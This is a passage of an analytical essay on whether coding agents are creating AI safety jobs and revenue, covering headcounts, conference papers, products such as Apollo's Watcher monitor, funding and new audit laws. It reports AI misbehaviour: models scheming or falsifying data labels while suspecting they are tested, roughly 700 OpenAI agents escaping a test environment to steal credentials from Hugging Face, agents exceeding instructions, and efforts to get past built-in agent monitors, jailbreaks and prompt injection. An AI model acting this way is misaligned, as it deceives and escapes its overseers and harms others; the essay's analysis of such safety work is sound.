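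### Why some estimates reach several thousand

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls the figure of 1,100 a likely undercount, for much the same reason as the Berkeley critic, and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, relying on personal knowledge of the organisations, is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Both figures come from the same circle, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates but hasn't published them.

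Training programmes could account for part of the difference. By one estimate, AI safety fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellowship lasts three months, that is 500 to 625 full-time equivalents, about the size of McAleese's whole technical list. The 2022 count included some trainees, while the 2025 count includes the staff of MATS, the largest programme, but has no row for its fellows.

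The people McAleese missed are mostly academics and employees of large firms who don't call their work AI safety, so counting them would lower the safety companies' share of the field. Safety companies are easier to count because they announce their purpose and usually have a team page. In the 2022 post, McAleese rated the estimates for all four safety companies as high-confidence, those for DeepMind and OpenAI as medium, and the one for Anthropic as low. The number of safety company jobs is therefore probably one of the firmer figures in the data.

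But the 2025 list omits Irregular, Haize Labs and the start-ups from Seldon Lab's first batch. For companies to have supplied half of the technical growth, the omitted firms would have needed to add about 263 people, the equivalent of nine more companies the size of Goodfire. Most of them had raised a seed round or less, so they can't have been hiring on that scale.

### Goodfire and Apollo in 2026

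No comparable count of the field seems to exist yet for 2026, when most of the venture money arrived. The remaining sources are the companies' own pages and some job sites.

Job sites list different headcounts for Goodfire. TrueUp, which tracks technology jobs, lists 40 employees, and Simplify lists 51 to 200. Built In SF's *Goodfire* lists 9, which must be years out of date. The first two could both be right if TrueUp's number is a few months older. Goodfire has therefore probably added between 11 people and a few dozen since September 2025.

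If the technical safety field kept growing at McAleese's fitted rate of 21 percent, it would gain about 127 people in a year. Eleven new employees at Goodfire would be 9 percent of that gain, and 22 would be 17 percent, which is a lot for one firm. All the safety companies together had supplied about 10 percent of the field's growth up to 2025, so their share may well be rising.

Many of the new jobs aren't research jobs. Of the 23 openings that TrueUp listed at Goodfire, at least 13 were for running or selling the business: six in marketing, three in sales, two in business operations and two in recruiting and personnel. Four were in software engineering. Built In SF also listed an opening for a recruiter who would hire only for sales, marketing, partnerships and customer support. This mix is unsurprising for a company that has just raised $150 million and has to find customers.

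Apollo Research gives fewer numbers. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in a new San Francisco office, with a target of ten or more by the end of the year, and announced another office in Washington. The company is hiring for research into scheming, meaning AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, and for a new team that builds monitors for coding agents. Growing the San Francisco office from three people to ten would create seven jobs, or fewer if some staff transfer from London.

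The monitoring team is the best example so far of agents creating safety jobs. It has a research half and a product half, and each is supposed to inform the other's work. The product half has since advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, who works directly with customers. Apollo says applicants don't need a background in AI safety. A grant-funded Apollo probably would not have created these jobs, and they may bring in people who would otherwise work at ordinary software companies. However, Apollo has advertised only a handful of these jobs, and they may not all have been filled.

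### Who writes the papers

Counting published papers is a way to check the field's growth without guessing staff numbers from websites. One project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 NeurIPS papers were not yet available. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent.

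The project then searched the opening pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an author's employer, a note of thanks or a passing mention. The project counted a company as the main organisation behind a paper only if the company's own authors had led the work.

About 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to an organisation on the list. MATS led with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every paper with at least one author from the organisation is counted, the frontier developers lead instead, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appeared in 10.

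The results suggest only an upper limit on safety companies' share of safety papers, because they don't report that share separately. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text (16 percent) had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The 2026 figure also covers frontier developers, nonprofits and donors, so the companies' share must be much smaller unless the list missed many start-ups. Most of the growth in published safety research has come from people outside the organisations that McAleese counted, as the Berkeley critic suspected.

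Papers are an imperfect measure of company work, because a start-up has less reason than a university to publish at conferences and may write a blog post instead or keep a useful method to itself. The project found only 53 papers on monitoring and 9 on control (ways of keeping an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage), although these subjects are the closest to what companies sell to users of agents. Interpretability, Goodfire's field, was the largest subject, with 657 papers. It was already the largest in 2023, before Goodfire existed, so a great deal of interpretability research evidently gets done without venture capital. The classification is also loose enough that a paper on making image recognition harder to fool could count as safety research while having little to do with severe risks.

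### New jobs and old ones

Even an exact headcount would not show how many of the jobs were additional. Pulse 2.0's *Goodfire* reports that the company's team includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and major universities. Suppose that half of Goodfire's 29 people in 2025 had left safety jobs that their old employers never refilled. The companies' net contribution since 2022 would then be about 18 jobs, or 5 percent of technical growth, instead of 32. The lists record only where people work now, so they can't show whether anything like this happened.

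Apollo and Luthien, which together had 20 people in 2025, will move from the nonprofit row to the company row in the next count. That change alone would raise employment at safety companies by a third.

It is also hard to tell from job titles how much safety work people do. Apollo's monitors are meant to catch both agents that leak passwords, which is ordinary security work, and agents that try to escape oversight, which is close to the centre of AI safety. An engineer on that team might do both in the same week. For mixed organisations, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety, but an outsider has very little basis for that guess at a company like Goodfire, which also does biology research.

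## Sales and contracts: what customers buy, and whether agents are the reason

Safety companies had added only 32 technical jobs by 2025, but most of their venture money arrived in 2026. The hiring it pays for will last only if revenue from customers eventually replaces money from investors. Safety and AI security companies mainly sell tests of new models, monitors for coding agents, simulated attacks, and analysis of what goes on inside a model. Only the monitors depend entirely on agents for their market.

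### Tests of new models

Frontier developers bring in outside evaluators for a second opinion on a model, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming. Its staff put a model in situations where deceiving people or sabotaging a task would help it reach a goal, then study what it does. The developer usually publishes a summary in the model's system card. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 of these evaluations between August 2024 and October 2026. Thirteen were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google and Meta.

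Testing doesn't always reassure the developer. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

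When Apollo Research became a company in January 2026, it cited fast-growing demand for this work. That growth is hard to see in the list, which has three evaluations from the last five months of 2024, seven from 2025, and eight from 2026 through mid-October. The pace was flat until the end of 2025 and then rose somewhat. Demand could still have grown in other ways, since individual evaluations may have become larger and the list leaves out joint research. But these are small projects. If each took four people six weeks, the eight in 2026 would total less than four years of full-time work for one person.

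It is also unclear how many of the 18 were sales. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline. Payment can be money or credits for using its models, and it never depends on the results. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts but no amounts. The excerpts make the contract terms confidential, presumably including the price, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish what it earns.

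Developers can also get tests from organisations that aren't selling anything. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers it had worked with: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). METR is a nonprofit and Apollo was still one at the time, so only Pattern Labs was a company. OpenAI clearly wanted the tests, but taxpayers and donors supported most of the testers.

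### Monitors for coding agents

Apollo Research launched Watcher in February 2026. Apollo's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects the logs of all the agents in an organisation. Watcher searches those logs for more than 20 kinds of failure, including lying to the user and ignoring instructions. Security teams can use it to investigate why an agent went wrong, and engineers to supervise several agents at once.

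A later version of Watcher also intervenes while the agent is working. It scores every action and lets routine ones through. If the agent is about to leak a password, delete servers or publish private code, it blocks the action and gives the reason. The customer also gets a record of everything the agents did.

However, Watcher is now free. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, anyone who uses Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can install it in under a minute. Teams that want to run it on their own machines have to contact Apollo, which doesn't quote a price. Apollo has since reported that "many organizations" use Watcher, without giving a number. This is evidence that people want a free monitor, which is much weaker than evidence that they will pay for one. Still, many software companies give a product away before charging for it, and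 Apollo gets useful feedback in the meantime.

Agent developers are building monitors too. Anthropic's auto mode allows or blocks Claude Code's next action, and OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, called auto-review. A business that gets a monitor with its agent may see little reason to buy another. It might still want an outside monitor, because a developer has an interest in making its own agent look safe and because one outside monitor could cover agents from several developers.

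These built-in monitors have created some work for Apollo, which ran pilot projects to look for ways to get past both. In the second project, in September 2026, Apollo found weaknesses in Codex auto-review that OpenAI is now working with Apollo to fix. So agents may lead to paid safety work even if businesses never pay for a separate monitor, but the customers would again be a few frontier developers.

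### Simulated attacks

In Alice's pre-release tests, known as red-teaming, researchers send a model malicious prompts and also give it tasks to carry out as an agent. They look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection, in which text the model reads during a task, such as a web page, contains instructions that hijack it. The developer gets a set of failures to fix. Anthropic, Google and Cohere buy this service, but Alice's chief executive would not tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested, as Dina reported.

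Alice sells a slightly different service to businesses that use AI. They write their own rules for what their system may do, then use Alice's software to simulate attacks and to check the system's inputs and outputs once it is live. Alice also publishes some of its own tests, which give an idea of what customers see. In November 2026 it ran a test unrelated to agents, putting 1,510 adversarial prompts through 14 image generators, and half of the resulting images were unsafe.

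Alice has published better sales figures than most of these companies, but it doesn't report how much of its nearly $100 million in annual revenue comes from AI rather than from its older trust and safety work. It does report that its AI business has grown by more than 500 percent in two years, to over six times its earlier size. AI revenue could therefore have grown from about $10 million a year to $60 million, or from about $2 million to $12 million, which would imply very different markets.

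Agents probably explain some of this growth. Alice argues in its announcement that mistakes have worse consequences as businesses let AI systems use real data and act on their own. But developers were paying people to jailbreak chatbots before agents worked well, and they would have needed more of this testing as chatbots spread, even without agents.

### Analysis of model internals

Goodfire's customers buy a platform for inspecting and adjusting their own models. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and the platform tries to identify which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts, so that customers can see what the model relies on and change it. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one part of the platform that finds flaws during training and another that monitors a model in use. Goodfire says that in one project it halved a model's hallucinations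 (false statements presented as fact).

Goodfire's product seems to be partly a service. PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* quotes the company as saying it works with customers in "a shared environment". If Goodfire's researchers have to take part in each project, its sales would create research jobs more directly than sales of software that customers run themselves.

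Much of the work that Goodfire publicises is in biology. SiliconANGLE names Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up, as one of its first customers. Prima Mente built a model of epigenetic data, which records chemical marks that affect how genes work. Goodfire's *Our Series B* reports that the search for Alzheimer's markers took place inside that model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools to extract biological concepts from its DNA model, Evo 2. Goodfire's *Mayo Clinic collaboration* says interpretability is useful here because a genomics model works in DNA sequences, which people can't read the way they read a chatbot's text, so scientists have to look inside the model to find out what it has learned.

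These biology models don't take actions such as deleting files or sending emails, so there is no risk of them exceeding their instructions. The Arc Institute was already one of Goodfire's earliest partners when Goodfire raised its Series A in April 2025. Demand from biology therefore supports the view that customers want interpretability, but agents can't be the reason for that demand.

The revenue from any of this is unclear. The Series A announcement gave no revenue figures or contract values, and it called the Arc Institute a collaborator, which may not mean it pays.

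### Developers, businesses and governments as buyers

Companies most often name frontier developers as their buyers, and there are few of them. Alice, for example, already works with eight of the ten leading labs. To grow much further in this market, a supplier has to sell more to each developer, but a developer that spends enough on outside help may decide to hire its own team instead. Losing even one customer would also hurt a supplier that has only a handful. OpenAI, for example, accounts for nearly three-quarters of Apollo's listed evaluations.

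Businesses that deploy agents are a much larger potential market. Apollo announced in January that it hoped to serve companies at the forefront of building or using agents first, and a broader market later. Luthien also hoped to serve businesses that deploy agents, and was in a hurry to ship products for that reason.

Insurers and investors could push these businesses to buy. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage argued that investors writing very large cheques might want audits, and said he had talked with insurers many times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had donated to AVERI. The donation shows real interest in auditing, but it would be more convincing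 if the insurer had required its customers to pay for audits.

Governments are the hardest buyers to assess. Apollo Research gave "significantly increased US government interest" as the reason for its Washington office. The office is meant to inform officials and develop policy, including on what governments should require when they buy AI, but the announcement mentions no government contract. The British and American institutes may buy tools from safety companies, but they also do their own testing, which includes some of the work these companies would like to sell, and they do it for free.

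### From unsupervised agents to safety jobs

Agents can create safety jobs through the market only if businesses already use them without much supervision, which they very likely do. TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith* reports that more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern agents on LangSmith, a product for recording and checking what agents do. That figure comes from LangChain itself and includes organisations that are only experimenting. Apollo cites a 2025 survey by Snyk, a security vendor, in which 80 percent of developers said they bypass their employer's security rules for AI code. Snyk has a commercial reason to publicise a high number, but the number would have to be greatly exaggerated for unsupervised agents to be rare.

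The agents' mistakes also have to be expensive. METR has catalogued dozens of cases in which agents went beyond what they were supposed to do, according to Alice's announcement, and Apollo says that the vast majority of known agent incidents involve coding agents. Dozens of cases is not many if thousands of organisations use agents, though most companies would probably keep an embarrassing failure quiet. Neither figure measures losses, which could range from an afternoon's work if an agent deletes a test database to millions if it deletes customer records.

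Insurance may eventually provide better evidence. According to Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a SAIF investment, is developing standards for insuring agents. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, so its premiums would be a more trustworthy estimate of the cost of failures than a security vendor's blog post. If insurers charged less to customers who installed monitors, businesses would also have a clear financial reason to buy them.

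The argument looks weakest at the step from expensive mistakes to paid monitoring. A business with an unreliable agent can instead give it fewer permissions, have an employee check its work, or buy ordinary software that makes it more dependable. Investors have put a lot of money into that last option. LangChain's $300 million round alone was nearly one and a half times the $207 million that Goodfire has raised in total. Temporal, whose software keeps agents and other long-running programs from breaking partway through, is valued at $12.55 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Inside Temporal's journey to a $12.55B valuation*), ten times as much as Goodfire.

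The comparison suggests that investors see a bigger market in getting agents to finish their work than in stopping them from doing something dangerous. It doesn't measure what businesses spend on each kind of product, because these are investors' bets and Temporal also serves programs that have nothing to do with AI. Companies that buy logging now may find it easier to add a safety product later, since a monitor can only judge recorded actions. But a tool that only keeps tasks running won't catch an agent that successfully completes a task it should never have started.

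Finally, the companies have to hire safety researchers. In its advertisement for Watcher engineers, Apollo also says it is "doubling down" on research into monitoring and control, and that its main obstacle is a shortage of people. Agents do seem to have led to research jobs here. But Watcher is free to use, so the money for those jobs presumably comes from investors, grants and Apollo's other work.

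Customers don't set all of Apollo's research priorities either. Demand for evaluations was one reason Apollo became a company, but by May 2026 its scheming team had made evaluations its second priority. The team now puts more effort into studying whether scheming will arise in future systems, because tests of today's models can't answer that question. This scientific reason would apply equally at a nonprofit.

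### After the break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the break-in had escaped from a test environment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. It says OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

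OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". So although a failure like this should help sell monitors, OpenAI needed to run the ones it had consistently more than it needed a better product. An outside company might help by pointing out gaps that OpenAI's own staff had overlooked.

OpenAI looked for outside help beyond the grant-funded Redwood Research. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the breaches. The price they considered was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. This episode is the clearest evidence that a failure by agents can make a developer want what a safety company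 has. Still, OpenAI only explored the purchase, and it may have had other reasons for doing so. An acquisition would also have moved Goodfire's researchers onto OpenAI's payroll without adding any to the field.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing evaluators inside the developer with the same access as employees. The argument is sound within its limits, but the proposal would also give Apollo a larger commercial role.

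In November OpenAI agreed to host staff from four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two years of full-time work in total, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The break-in probably made OpenAI more willing, but it wasn't the only pressure. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the idea to a pledge by Anthropic that Altman then matched, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic also came close to an agreement to test each other's systems, which would have involved no start-up, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

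Hugging Face was in a different position, because the agents that attacked it belonged to someone else. Watcher supervises a customer's own agents, so it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out. A company worried about other people's agents needs stronger passwords, faster software updates and better intrusion detection, which it can buy from ordinary security firms.

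## Timing and rival causes: philanthropy, public alarm and law

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in nearly two years after Goodfire first raised money, so the break-in can't have started the growth of safety companies, though it may have helped sustain it. Dates can rule out other explanations in the same way, but they are much less useful for choosing among those that remain, because grants, venture funding, the use of agents and public worry all increased between 2024 and 2026.

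### Causes that came too late

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Conjecture starts, with venture capital | Company |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and begins supporting outside tests | AI system |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and chief executives sign a statement on extinction risk | Alarm |
| Jun 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives Apollo Research $1.5M | Grant |
| Aug 2024 | Goodfire announces its seed round | Company |
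| Sep 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a reasoning model | AI system |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a coding agent | AI system |
| Apr 2025 | Goodfire announces its Series A | Company |
| May 2025 | OpenAI releases its Codex coding agent | AI system |
| Sep 2025 | Irregular announces $80M | Company |
| Jan 2026 | Apollo Research becomes a company | Company |
| Feb 2026 | Goodfire announces its Series B | Company |
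| Jul 2026 | Illinois enacts an audit duty for frontier developers | Law |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Alarm |
| Jul 2026 | Coefficient Giving announces $160M for one research group | Grant |
| Aug 2026 | Alice raises $140M | Company |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Alarm |
| Sep 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary pledge |
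| Nov 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | Contract |
| 31 Dec 2026 | Accord deadline for hiring outside auditors | Voluntary pledge |
| Jan 2028 | Illinois audits begin | Law |

In September 2026 Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the subject jumped. By then Goodfire had closed all three of its rounds and Apollo had been a company for eight months. Of the $773 million that safety and AI security companies raised, at least $521 million, about two-thirds, came before that month. HiddenLayer announced its $100 million round in September, but investors usually take weeks or months to agree on terms, so the alarm probably didn't prompt that round either. The Illinois law and the White House Accord also came too late to explain the rounds before September, unless investors expected them.

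Agents also came too late to explain some of the growth. Claude Code's preview came six months after Goodfire's seed round and twenty months after Apollo's first grant. McAleese's second headcount dates from September 2025, only seven months after the preview, so most of the growth from 400 to 1,100 people happened before businesses could buy a coding agent capable enough to be dangerous.

Developers wanted outside tests before then. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of unfinished models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. While OpenAI was developing o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, Apollo tested the model for scheming and METR tested how well it could work on its own, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. More capable models gave developers a reason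 to want these tests whether or not any business had deployed an agent.

### Grants compared with venture capital

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, 1.7 times the total Goodfire has raised.

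These figures are higher than outsiders' estimates. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024 at $63.6 million, less than 40% of the foundation's own figure. The foundation probably counts more kinds of work, and not all of its grants appear in its public database.

The best source for the other donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. It lists $409 million for Coefficient in 2025, but that includes a fund for other global catastrophes, so the table below uses Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. The table also counts only the 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants that went to AI, a share taken from *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025).

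| Year | Grants | Safety company rounds | Safety and AI security rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185M–$243M | $7M | $7M |
| 2025 | about $500M | $50M | $163M |
| 2026 | $1.5B–$1.9B expected | $150M | $603M |

The 2024 range is wide because sources give different figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has said only that its 2025 total was more than twice its 2024 total. The upper figure for 2026 is the sum of Manifund's list. The lower figure leaves out two funders that mostly pass on other donors' money. It also leaves out the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

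In 2025, donors gave about three times as much as investors put into the safety and AI security companies counted here, and ten times as much as they put into safety companies alone. The ratio for safety companies alone looks similar for 2026. At $500,000 per person per year, the 2025 grants would pay for 1,000 people for a year, and Goodfire's Series A would pay for 100. Neither sum went entirely to researchers. Grants also pay for policy work and conferences, and many of them, like venture rounds, cover several years.

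Individual grants now rival venture rounds in size. Coefficient granted $160 million, more than Goodfire's Series B, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will help it roughly triple its capacity over three years. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The size of these grants makes it unlikely that safety researchers turned to venture capital because donations were declining.

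Some of the new philanthropy resembles venture capital. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the "pre-seed" stage, $2 million to $20 million at "seed", and $20 million to more than $200 million at "scale". Coefficient also buys shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient gives those shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it won't profit from companies affected by the AI policies it supports. The malaria charity says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If that happens, future venture totals will include a good deal of donors' money, so a rise in those totals will be weaker evidence of commercial demand.

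### What the grants bought for later companies

A $1.5 million startup grant funded Apollo to study how to evaluate whether AI models are safe, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception. Apollo's first listed evaluation for a developer came fourteen months later, in August 2024. Scheming evaluations are still among its main products, so a donor paid to develop them before there was much of a market. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo another $2.2 million for general support, and a German foundation set up by the technology investor Jan Beckers also supported it.

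Grants also helped train the founders. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that relies heavily on other people's estimates, lists Apollo among the organisations founded by alumni of the training programme MATS, and reports that Open Philanthropy gave MATS $23.6 million. MATS now takes around 100 people a year and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports MATS's claim that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. A programme this selective would probably have a high percentage even if it taught very little, since many of the people it admits were already headed for the field.

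The case for philanthropy as a cause is weaker for Goodfire. Venture investors funded it from its seed round on, and it hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities. Those employers had paid for much of the research it built on, partly out of company revenue. Donors may have funded the training of some of its staff, but Goodfire received no grant comparable to Apollo's.

Commercial demand for Apollo's work seems to have come after a donor had paid for its first jobs, though demand may have caused later growth, including the team that builds Watcher.

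### What public alarm changed

The alarm of September 2026 followed earlier warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UK's AI Security Institute began the same year. Public bodies account for 136, or about 19 percent, of the roughly 700 jobs the field added by 2025. Governments might have created some of these jobs anyway, but worry about AI explains them better than commercial demand does.

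AI had become much more prominent, but public alarm had not yet brought in much money from new donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a July 2026 version of Manifund's list posted on LessWrong, reported that nearly all the big funders had been giving for a long time, with the exception of the OpenAI Foundation.

Some funders did commit money soon after Coxon's resignation. On September 14 Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and a day later Mercor, which sells AI training data, committed $5 million. But Beckers's foundation has supported safety groups since 2023, so his interest in the field predates the resignation. Even if he spends the full amount in three years, it will add only about €17 million a year, which is small compared with what Coefficient already gives.

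The alarm had a clearer effect on what developers promised. On September 12 OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on September 29 six companies signed the Accord. But some of this activity began earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had prompted those talks. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves.

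### How rules create buyers early

A developer that must pass an audit in 2028 has to start spending before then. It needs written procedures, controls that enforce them, and a way to check whether the controls work. It also has to compete with other developers for a suitable auditor. Audit firms have to hire experts before they can bid. A law can therefore create safety jobs a year or more before its deadline.

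The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the best example so far. California and New York also require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Illinois requires one every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking that the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so, which is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe.

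The law applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company covered, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue and might be less than the audit costs. Publicity may be the stronger incentive. Developers must post a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so customers and investors would notice a bad result or a missing one.

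These audits could add many jobs to a small field and still disappoint investors, because very few companies are large enough to need them. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on the audit and on preparing for it, the total of $50 million would pay for 100 jobs at $500,000 per person. That is three times as many jobs as safety companies had added by 2025. But $50 million is far less than the $1.6 billion in yearly sales that Goodfire's investors might need for a tenfold return.

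The White House Accord has a shorter schedule. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that its six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place). The text they signed in September contained no dates, but on December 3, 2026 they agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Four weeks isn't long enough to build an audit firm, so the deadline favours existing suppliers.

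The Accord is still voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet the deadline by signing a small contract. OpenAI had signed up its four assessors on November 16, before there was any deadline. Mowshowitz thinks this plausibly fulfils the Accord but falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The pledge, the Accord and the break-in all came within four months, so it is impossible to tell which of them led to the contracts.

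Safety companies may not get most of this business. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and established auditors want the work too. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance, and the headline of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the Accord. Desai has an obvious interest in stricter audit rules, but the article also suggests that firms outside the safety field see a market here. If those firms win the work, the law will create audit jobs that McAleese might not count as AI safety.

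Legally required purchases also complicate the claim about commercial demand. If a developer hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law, the fee would look like any other sale in a safety company's accounts. But the legislature created that demand, and would have done so even if no business had lost money to a runaway agent.

### Lawsuits and the safeguards that followed

*Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that companies rarely invest in safety until neglecting it starts to cost them money. The post's evidence comes mainly from lawsuits and official investigations.

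One example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users had it produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The post cites estimates that Grok produced 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women, and about 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days. At first xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". After California's attorney general opened an investigation, the company added technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics said the subscriber limit meant xAI was now charging for the abuse.

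The other main example is Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Families sued after the suicides of young users. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son was one of those users, brought one of the cases. According to the post, the company announced new safety features only after it was sued. It has since agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

The order of events supports the post's argument, though less strongly than it might seem. Press coverage and public anger were growing at the same time as the legal pressure, and either could have led xAI to act. Two scandals are also weak evidence of how often companies add safeguards unprompted, because a safeguard that works doesn't make the news. Still, ordinary customers don't appear to have forced the change in either case. Many of Grok's users were requesting the images the restrictions were meant to stop.

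These cases don't support the claim about agents, because the harm came from an image generator and a companion chatbot. The post also doesn't report that xAI or Character.AI bought anything from a safety company, and both could use their own engineers to restrict their products. Lawsuits may create a market later if insurers or courts start to expect outside testing. The post predicts something similar by analogy with cybersecurity, where costly breaches led to large firms such as CrowdStrike. So far, its examples are better evidence that legal pressure leads companies to add safeguards than that it creates safety jobs.

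### What a better test would need

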